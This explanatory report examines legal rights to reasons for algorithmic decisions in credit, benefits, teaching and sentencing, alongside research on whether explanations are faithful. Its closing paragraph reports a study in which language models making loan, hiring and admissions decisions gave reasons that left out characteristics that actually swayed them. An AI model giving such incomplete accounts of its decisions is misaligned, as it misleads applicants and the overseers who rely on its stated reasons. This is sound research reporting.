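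The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which stayed the same. A lender that can't work out its principal reasons still can't state them accurately, whatever technology it uses. The rule against ticking the nearest item also remains, so the example about the profession should still hold.

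The example about shopping has weaker legal support. The CFPB had wanted lenders to give more detail about the purchases or shops that counted against the customer. Under the surviving commentary, a lender can name a factor without explaining how or why it mattered, so it could now argue that "purchasing history" is a factor just like "length of residence". A court might well reject this argument, since a purchasing history can contain thousands of facts and a length of residence is only one. But a customer who sued could no longer rely on the regulator's published interpretation.

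### A track-record standard for scorecards that use age

Regulation B also contains a standard for a scoring system's track record, though it applies only if the lender wants to use age as a predictive factor. ECOA generally prohibits discrimination by age. A scoring system may nevertheless take age into account if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Section 1002.2(p) sets four criteria for this, which also appear in the Code of Federal Regulations in the Federal Reserve's version:

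- The system's data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its purpose must be to evaluate applicants with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts low.
- Its developers must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

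Even a scoring system that meets all four criteria may not deduct points for age from applicants aged 62 or over. It can give a 30-year-old fewer points for age than a 50-year-old, but it must give a 70-year-old at least as many as the most favoured younger group.

The CFPB suggests that a lender could revalidate its system by calculating the delinquency rate for each score interval, which is the share of borrowers in that interval who fall behind on payments. The 18% in the record letter is a similar figure. Suppose the rate used to be 18% for borrowers with 75 to 79 points and 12% for those with 80 to 84. If both rates are now 15%, the score no longer separates the two groups, and the lender may have to adjust it. The lender is also responsible for validating a system on its own data, even if it bought the system. Simply accepting a supplier's assurances, as most firms in the Bank of England's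 survey mainly did for their outside systems, would not meet this standard.

The standard is more concrete than the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, but it protects applicants only indirectly. It sets no minimum accuracy or fixed interval for revalidation, and it gives applicants no right to see the results. A lender may go on using a system that fails the standard, but the system then counts as "judgmental" and may use age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will continue after she retires. A lender that leaves age out of its scorecard doesn't have to meet the four criteria at all, although banking supervisors may have expectations of their own. The criteria also concern the lender's interests, so a lender can meet them with a system that keeps bad debts low but refuses many people who would have repaid. The lender seldom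 learns how those people would have done.

### Discrimination after the effects test

A lender can give accurate reasons, use a statistically sound scorecard and still refuse one group far more often than another. Regulation B used to allow challenges to such outcomes under the effects test, also known as disparate impact. A practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a practice with less unequal effects could reasonably meet the same need.

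Suppose a bank's scorecard deducts points from applicants who have lived only briefly at their current address, and the bank refuses 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 150 of 1,000 white applicants. The bank argues that people who move often are more likely to default. Its critics show that a record of rent payments predicts default equally well, and that the bank would refuse only 200 of the Black applicants if it used that record instead. Under the effects test, the bank could have lost this case, even though its refusal letters accurately gave "length of residence" as a reason.

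In April 2026, the CFPB removed the test. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), takes effect on 21 July and limits the ban to intentional discrimination. Neutral criteria remain illegal if a lender designs or applies them as proxies in order to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The bank in the example would therefore be liable only if someone could prove that it penalised short residence for that purpose. The CFPB also deleted a remark in its commentary on section 1002.2(p) that people could challenge neutral factors in a scoring system because of their effects.

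The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. In the agency's view, the act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law. The agency also worries that lenders would consider race when designing their policies in order to avoid liability. It received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

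One of the critics is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that regulators and courts had accepted the test for 50 years, and that the Supreme Court read similar wording in employment law to cover effects. The act's history supports the critics. The 1976 Senate report that explained the duty to give reasons also left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB acknowledges this passage but gives the act's text more weight. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down.

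Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and under some state laws for credit cards and car loans. But the CFPB has stated that some consumers may face reduced legal protections or greater barriers to credit, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office.

The April rule did not change the adverse action notice, so applicants will still receive reasons. These reasons can expose discrimination if they are false or if the lender applies them inconsistently. Detecting either problem usually requires comparing many applicants, which the CFPB has made harder for small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of 1 May 2026 removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on these loans. Regulators could have used those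 data to check, for example, whether lenders cite poor collateral more often when they refuse firms owned by women.

### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an AI act that would have required a fuller explanation than the federal notice. After an adverse decision, a company would have had to tell the person its principal reasons, how much the AI system had contributed, and what kinds of data it had used. The person could have corrected wrong data and, where technically feasible, appealed to a human. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect.

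Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules on automated decisions. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026) reports that the rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial or lending services. Lenders will therefore have to consider decisions about existing borrowers as well as applicants. The rules also specify when a company may decline a request for human review. The federal notice rules give refused applicants no right to such a review.

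California's privacy agency has adopted regulations on automated decisions in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, which businesses must comply with by 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review takes a system outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must notify people before using a covered system and, on request, explain its logic and its role in a decision. In many cases they must also let people opt out, or appeal to a human instead.

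A refused loan applicant may gain little from this, however. California's privacy law exempts personal information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers. That includes most of what a bank collects when she applies for a personal loan, so the federal adverse action notice remains her main source of reasons for the refusal.

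## Reasons and fair procedure when government uses algorithms

The US Constitution requires government agencies, but not private banks, to follow fair procedure. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the courts count an existing welfare benefit or a teacher's contract as property. An agency that cuts such a benefit must therefore give reasons even if no statute like ECOA requires it. European courts have reached similar results through administrative and human rights law.

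### What the reasons are for

A court reviewing a benefit cut must determine whether the agency applied the right rule to the right facts. It can hardly do so if the agency has not recorded its reasons. Having to write down reasons also makes officials more careful. An official who must explain why a man with cerebral palsy needs less care than last year, although his condition hasn't changed, may notice that there is no good explanation.

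The man himself needs the reasons to respond. If the agency tells him that his budget fell because he can now get dressed without help, he can bring a doctor's letter to show that he can't. If he isn't given a reason, he doesn't know what to dispute, as happened to many people in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Michigan's unemployment system.

When an official simply adopts a figure from a computer, reasons cannot serve any of these purposes unless someone knows how the computer produced the figure.

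### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* largely determines how much procedure the Constitution requires. George Eldridge had received disability benefits for about four years when officials concluded that he was no longer disabled. They told him their reasons, invited him to respond in writing and then stopped the payments. He could have a hearing afterwards, but argued that he should have had one first. The Court weighed three factors and ruled against him.

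One factor is the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose. The Court considered disability benefits less urgent than welfare payments, which go only to people with little else to live on. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required agencies to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments.

The second factor is the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards. This makes reliability part of the law of fair procedure. In Eldridge's case, the parties disagreed about how to measure it. Officials had reversed 3.3% of all decisions, but 58.6% of those that people appealed after a first review. The Court thought bare statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. But it counted the agency's practice of giving reasons and opening its files as protection against mistakes.

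The third factor is the government's interest, including the money and staff time that a further safeguard would cost.

A safeguard is worth having if (*p* − *q*)*V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of a wrong decision without the safeguard, *q* is the probability with it, *V* is what a wrong decision costs the person, and *C* is what the safeguard costs the government per case. Suppose an agency cuts the home care of 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. A full explanation costs $50 per person and enables 40 of the 100 to win back care worth $8,000 each. The agency spends $50,000 to prevent losses of $320,000. If it were wrong about only 10 people and the same share succeeded, it would spend $50,000 to prevent losses of $32,000.

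Courts do not calculate like this, and they require at least some notice of the reasons. But the example shows that, under the second factor, the more reliable an agency can prove its system to be, the weaker the case for additional safeguards.

### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for the care of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. Each year an assessor recorded a person's needs on a form, and software calculated a budget from the answers. For one woman the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made similar adjustments for her other needs.

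After Idaho introduced a new formula around 2011, some budgets fell by as much as 42%. According to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Several participants sued, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found fault with both the explanations and the formula.

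The court had already rejected two versions of the state's budget notice because they did not explain why a budget had fallen, and it now rejected a third. Under that version, an assessor could have ticked a box to confirm that she had "verified" an improvement in a man's speech without recording who had told her about it, so he could not have challenged her source.

The state started with the records of 3,512 participants but built the formula from only 733, because so many of the records contained errors or gaps. Its own programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them. The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. In its defence, the state said that the average participant spent less than their budget. The court answered that hundreds of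 people could still have inadequate budgets.

Before the state abolished a form of human review called reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they looked at. People who were content with their budgets had little reason to ask for a review, so this figure, like the 58.6% in Eldridge's case, is not the error rate for everyone. It still suggests that human review was a valuable safeguard under the second *Mathews* factor.

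The remaining appeal was a poor substitute. Officials would raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Participants could not use the assessment booklet as evidence at a hearing because its publisher feared losing money if people copied it. Applying *Mathews*, the court weighed that loss against the risk of scoring errors and ordered the state to provide the necessary pages. It also required the state to find a competent helper for each participant who appealed. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and anyone who could not read would need help with even a clear explanation.

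The court treated the missing reasons and the unreliable formula as separate violations. An earlier injunction had required the state to let participants copy documents it used to calculate their budgets, but access didn't make the formula reliable, so the court also ordered a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. The ACLU of Idaho, which brought the case, reports on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state had still not introduced a fair system years after a 2016 settlement, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up progress.

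### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district used a score to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A software company, SAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district classed teachers with a score of −2 or less as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. An expert for the teachers said there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

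SAS kept its method secret from the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would. If the district corrected one teacher's data, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. A teacher therefore could not verify her score without the data behind all the others.

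In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas distinguished two meanings of accuracy. A teacher's score can be accurate in the sense that SAS used the right data and calculated it correctly, but it may still not measure good teaching.

The teachers succeeded in their challenge to the calculation. The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The teachers, too, had to have a chance to test the evidence themselves. SAS did not have to reveal its trade secrets, but a public agency that dismisses people on the basis of an algorithm too secret for due process has to give up the policy.

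The teachers lost their challenge to whether the scores measured good teaching. To win, they would have had to show that the district had no rational basis for using the scores, and one of their own experts conceded that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The court also cited a Tennessee judge who had accepted scores with a 68% confidence level because a civil court can decide a case on a 51% probability. That comparison is shaky because a confidence level describes how a statistical method performs over many samples, not how likely it is that a particular teacher is ineffective.

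The fault in Houston was that nobody outside SAS could check the calculation. The court did not find that any score was wrong, and its decision only let the teachers' claim go to trial. Education Week (2017) reported in October that the two sides had settled. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, said the settlement would in practice end dismissals over such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

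### Wisconsin's secret risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk scores, and imposed two consecutive sentences that included six years in prison.

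Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that he had this right but upheld the sentence. It noted that he had been able to check 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, such as how often the police had arrested him. Checking these would have helped him find incorrect entries, but not errors in the weighting.

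Wisconsin had not completed a study of COMPAS's accuracy for the state's population, and studies from elsewhere reached conflicting conclusions about how well it predicted reoffending and whether it overstated the risk for minority defendants. The court said it was not in a position to judge this research.

It allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, with restrictions. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn them that:

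- the weights are secret;
- the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities;
- nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs constant monitoring;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be unreliable, but not how much to discount it. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen all of them, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he had said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

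Loomis had complained about missing reasons and unproven accuracy, and the court accepted the facts behind both complaints. It found no violation because the judge had sufficient reasons of his own. This result is a little odd, since a score that doesn't affect the decision does no harm but also has no use. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. It had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

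### Home care in Arkansas

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should receive. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes Bradley Ledgerwood, a local politician with cerebral palsy who needs help with eating, dressing and moving. After a nurse assessed him, the state paid for 56 hours of care a week, which his parents provided. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm, and almost half the people in the programme had their services reduced.

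In November 2016, a federal court ruled that the state's notices were inadequate and ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, with reference to the algorithm's method and the person's own health conditions. Ledgerwood and others then sued in a state court. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They won in May 2018. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court held that the department had not properly told the public what it was changing when it adopted the new method, and barred it from using the algorithm until it did.

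Neither ruling depended on whether the algorithm was accurate, but lawyers found errors in it during the litigation. The Markup (2020) reports that the supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this had lowered the hours of hundreds of people. As with Amazon's CV-screening system, a letter to one person would probably not have revealed the pattern.

Brant Fries, a health researcher who designed the system, thought Arkansas had introduced it badly, but IHPI reports that he saw no problem with most people being unable to understand it. He said that his washing machine wasn't simple either, and that at some point people would have to trust that experts had worked out a sensible method. His argument rests on the studies behind the system, which could not show that the supplier had programmed the Arkansas version correctly.

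Arkansas could not easily go back to having nurses decide the hours. In June 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the federal Medicaid agency told the state that it would not approve a method that left the hours to professional discretion. In 2019 Arkansas introduced another algorithm, and more people sued over lost care and poor notices. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states, held that people have a "clearly established" right to adequate notice when an agency reduces their benefits. Officials who violate a clearly established right can be personally liable for damages.

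A right to reasons can still be hard to enforce. In August 2025 the same appeals court dismissed a case brought by Gillian Filyaw, whose Medicaid coverage Nebraska had ended with a notice she considered inadequate. ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* explains that the state's constitutional immunity from lawsuits protected its officials because she had not alleged an ongoing violation. The case was not about an algorithm, but someone who receives an unexplained automated decision could face the same obstacle. The people in the Arkansas case avoided it because the state reassessed them every year and could repeat the violation. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether immunity applies in cases like Filyaw's.

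Nebraska has also adopted an algorithm to allocate home care. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* announces a lawsuit over the system by Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities. News From The States reports that two parents told a state committee they had found seven errors in the algorithm's calculations. The parents are mental health professionals, and few families could do such an analysis themselves.

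### Rulings in the Netherlands, France and Italy

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different public bodies and pick out people who might be committing tax or benefits fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model or the indicators it used. In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation on SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

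Article 8 allows a government to interfere with privacy if it has a good enough reason and does not go further than necessary. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason, but without seeing the model it could not tell whether the interference was proportionate or whether the system discriminated. The people SyRI flagged were in an even weaker position, because the government did not have to tell them they had been flagged. The court was not persuaded that the authorities had to keep the model secret (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The fault was the missing explanation, which left the model's accuracy unproven. In a University of Antwerp summary, the main lesson is "transparency in the interest of verifiability".

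France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, set a stricter condition in June 2018 when it upheld a law letting public bodies make more decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm. The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. It therefore may not base a decision solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose because of a legally protected secret.

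This limit still allows some machine learning. It does not cover a model that an agency trains once and then leaves unchanged, because such a model does not revise its own rules, although the agency must still be able to explain it. The limit also does not apply if an official makes the decision with the system's help. People could then dispute whether the human contribution was real, as they did over Uber's staff in Amsterdam.

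After a school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. It sent some experienced teachers hundreds of kilometres from home while less experienced colleagues got the places they had asked for. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers. The court welcomed automation for routine decisions, but held that the affected people and the courts must be able to learn who designed an algorithm, what data it uses and how it reaches a decision. It found the procedure invalid because nobody could understand how the ministry's algorithm had distributed the posts.

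The Council of State went further in December 2019. It held that companies that supply algorithms to public bodies cannot use trade secrecy to prevent this disclosure, because they accept the duty of transparency when they take on the work. It also required that a human be able to check and overturn the result, and that the agency prevent discrimination. The Texas court, by contrast, let SAS keep its secrets and put the burden on the school district.

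### Explanation as a check and as a duty in itself

Most of these rulings suggest that courts value an explanation because it helps someone check a decision. Houston's teachers knew they could lose their jobs over low scores, but they had no way to verify the scores. The judges in The Hague wanted to see the risk model so they could test the government's claims about it.

If explanations served only to let people check decisions, a government could offer proof of reliability instead. In another dispute about teacher scores, a New Mexico court barred the state from imposing consequences on teachers until the state showed that its system was reliable, valid, fair and uniform, according to the National Education Policy Center.

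The French limit fits this view less well. An agency could not use a self-revising system as the sole basis for a decision even if the system were right 99% of the time. The Italian court also considered it a defect in itself that nobody could understand the assignments, although it pointed to the absurd results as well.

American law contains a similar idea. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the right to fair procedure does not depend on whether the person would have won. The case concerned pupils whose schools had suspended them without a proper hearing. Even if the suspensions were justified, the pupils could claim damages of up to one dollar for the unfair procedure. The Texas court quoted another passage from the decision, according to which due process is meant both to reduce mistakes and to make people feel that the government has treated them fairly.

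None of the American cases about algorithms tested what happens when an agency meets one of these purposes but not another. Idaho had not tested its formula, Houston had not checked its scores and Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS, so no agency could argue that its record made an explanation unnecessary. An agency with an excellent record would probably still have to give reasons for cutting someone's benefits. If it gave none and the cut turned out to be correct, the person might win her case but receive only a dollar in damages.

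## Whether explanations are true and help people find errors

A bank that uses a complex machine learning model needs a separate procedure to work out the reasons for a refusal, and that procedure involves its own choices. Even an accurate explanation may not help the reader notice that the decision is wrong.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Attribution, a common approach, assigns each input a share of the score. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a version that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. This version compares a refused applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. The software switches the factors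 one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

Suppose a model assigns risk points and the bank refuses anyone with more than 30. The reference applicant uses 30% of her card limits, has a 10-year credit history and gets 10 points. The refused applicant uses 90%, has a two-year history and gets 45. The higher card use alone would add 10 points to the reference score, and the shorter history alone would add 5. Together they add 35 because the model treats the combination as especially risky.

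| Order of switching | Points added by card use | Points added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 10 | 25 |
| History first | 30 | 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

Card use gets the larger share, so the bank would list it first. But the bank might choose a different reference applicant, who uses 70% of her limits, has a 15-year history and gets 12 points. If switching only card use gives 16 points and switching only history gives 33, the same calculation attributes 8 points to card use and 25 to history. Short history is now the main reason, although the model and the refused applicant are the same. Lenders with simple scorecards have a similar choice between comparison groups.

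With 20 factors, the calculation has more than a million combinations to score, so software usually estimates the averages. Switching factors separately can also produce profiles of people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history, and a model's scores for these profiles may mean little.

### What counts as a faithful explanation

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness. One test is to keep only the factors named in the explanation and see whether the model still reaches the same result. Another is to remove only those factors and see whether the result changes. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

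*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. An explanation that mentions only the assets does perfectly on the first test, because the assets alone lead to a refusal. It fails the second because the family would still be refused over the home, even if its assets were below the limit.

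Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither kind of test is correct for every purpose. What an explanation should claim, and so what makes it accurate, depends on how it will be used. An agency that only has to show a lawful ground for refusing the family could rely on the first test. The family needs an explanation that passes the second. Without one, they may sell their investments and be refused again.

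An explanation short enough to read also has to leave things out, which makes abuse possible. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that a decision almost always has several possible explanations, and that some can make a biased model look fair. An institution can therefore give an explanation that hides a factor its model uses.

### Searching for a counterfactual

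To create a counterfactual explanation, software tries altered versions of the applicant's data and looks for the smallest change that would produce a different result. This method doesn't divide up the score, and it needs access only to the model's outputs, not its inner workings.

But someone has to define "smallest", and there is no obvious way to compare a higher income with a longer credit history. In the example with the first reference profile, the refused applicant would get 15 points if she cut her card use to 30%, and 20 if her history were 10 years long. Either change would get her the loan. The bank could truthfully tell her about the card use, which she may be able to reduce within months, or about the history, which would take her eight years to build. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that counterfactual information could be enough, but it did not say which counterfactual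 a company must choose.

The philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when an institution picks the explanation that suits its own interests. They would require institutions to give the explanation that best shows why the system decided as it did. Huang and Grote think this requirement is too weak for contesting a decision. For example, a job applicant who would have been hired if he were white has grounds to complain even if race was not the main reason he was rejected.

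A counterfactual can also be true of the model and still be poor advice. The search usually treats factors as independent, although a change in someone's income is likely to affect her savings. The predicted benefit can also be very uncertain, as Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) found for insurance pricing in *From Explaining to Enabling*. For one policyholder, moving belongings to the upper floors lowered the predicted loss ratio, a measure of expected flood claims, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the new prediction was so uncertain that its upper estimate was 0.56, worse than the original prediction. In a test on synthetic data about drivers, they required 80% confidence that the actual outcome would meet the target. Only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations from four search methods passed.

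### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals expose different kinds of faulty decisions, starting with discrimination. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs at companies that used a personality test to screen applicants. To contest a rejection, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his result and that the illness was irrelevant to the work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same result might not have any.

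A counterfactual about race or sex needs less further argument, but there may be many to check. A system might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, checking every combination of *n* characteristics takes 2^*n* − 1 counterfactuals, which is 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Changing only her race in the data would also reveal nothing if the system doesn't use race but uses her postcode, which can be a close substitute in a segregated city.

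The second kind of fault is a pattern that holds for most people but not for the person the prediction is about. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassaemia, could challenge his fatigue prediction if the hospital told him that his diet had made the difference. But many other counterfactuals about him are also true. To know which one would be useful, the hospital would need to know where its model goes wrong, and if it knew that, it could probably have fixed the model already.

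The third group is errors in the data or the computation. As in Aisha's mortgage case, a counterfactual exposes these only by luck, and asking people to confirm their data works better. But if the bank recorded her debts and income correctly and used the wrong formula for the ratio, she would also need to see the calculated ratio.

Huang and Grote do not claim that their list is complete, and they assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated. If an official makes the final decision, a counterfactual about the model doesn't show how the official used its output. No statement about one person's data can reveal that a model predicts the wrong thing for everyone, for instance because it uses the cost of past treatment to measure how ill people are.

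### Letting people question the system

Since no institution can know in advance which counterfactual a person needs, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the system their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then whether the answer would change if he were of another race. Aisha could enter her true debt ratio and see that the system would approve her. People could use facts about themselves that the institution doesn't have, and the institution could no longer choose the answer that suits it.

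The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People would then have to decide whether to test their most plausible suspicion first or spread their questions across, say, their finances, behaviour and demographic characteristics.

Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own habits but not which of them matter. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to the test. A published summary of the factors that usually affect the model's output most would help. A case worker who knows the system and has seen earlier disputes would also help, by asking the right questions as a doctor does.

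All this costs money, and the answers might reveal business secrets or help people, especially those already well off, game the system. Critics also object that nobody demands this much openness from human decision-makers. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense and risk is acceptable, but argue that leaving all checking to experts would give affected people no say in their own cases. Their proposal is a philosophical sketch, and they report no trial of it. It would work only if the answers came from the model that made the decision. An institution willing to send a false letter could also give false answers, although it would have to keep them consistent.

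### Experiments on explanations and reliance

The best-known experiments study people who see a system's recommendation and decide whether to follow it, as a loan officer or benefits official might. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants across four experiments estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone in the main groups saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated the predictions. The model used two features in some groups and eight in others.

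People who saw the calculation with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model greatly overpriced because it valued each bathroom at $350,000. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. They probably had too much information to take in, since the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In another experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the calculation corrected its mistakes better than before. An agency could copy this by having officials assess a case before they see the score.

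Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer did worse when that answer was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes were easy to spot.

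More recent work tests whether explanations can make an unfair system look acceptable. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8%.

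Eighty-three participants each saw eight candidates, along with the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the name of the university where the model was developed. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other data, and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

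The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and followed it in 89.3% of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with 75.3%. It also trusted the model more than the first group did. The first group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 out of 7 on average, while the other two rated it at 4.8. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or sex, more than in either of the others. Nobody worked out what the model was doing. The sample was small and the model was extreme, but such obvious discrimination should have been easier to notice than subtler discrimination.

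Explanations can be more helpful if they contain the relevant facts. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2026 parole experiment, participants saw explanations that highlighted racial bias in an AI system's recommendations, and their decisions improved slightly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bansal and Correll recruited ordinary people online, not professionals. Loan officers have more training but also more cases and less time, so the results may not apply directly to them. The results still give an agency reason to test whether its reviewers catch more errors with an explanation before it counts their review as a safeguard.

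We can learn even less from these experiments about people affected by a decision. None of the participants was judging a decision about themselves, so they had neither Aisha's knowledge of her own debts nor her motive to look for a mistake. The Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports did involve affected people, but they received their data and guidance, not an explanation of a model.

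### Reasons written by language models

A language model can decide on a loan application and give reasons that look like those an official would give, but it may have used something it doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models from 2025 on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions. The researchers changed one characteristic of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed. They counted a characteristic as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

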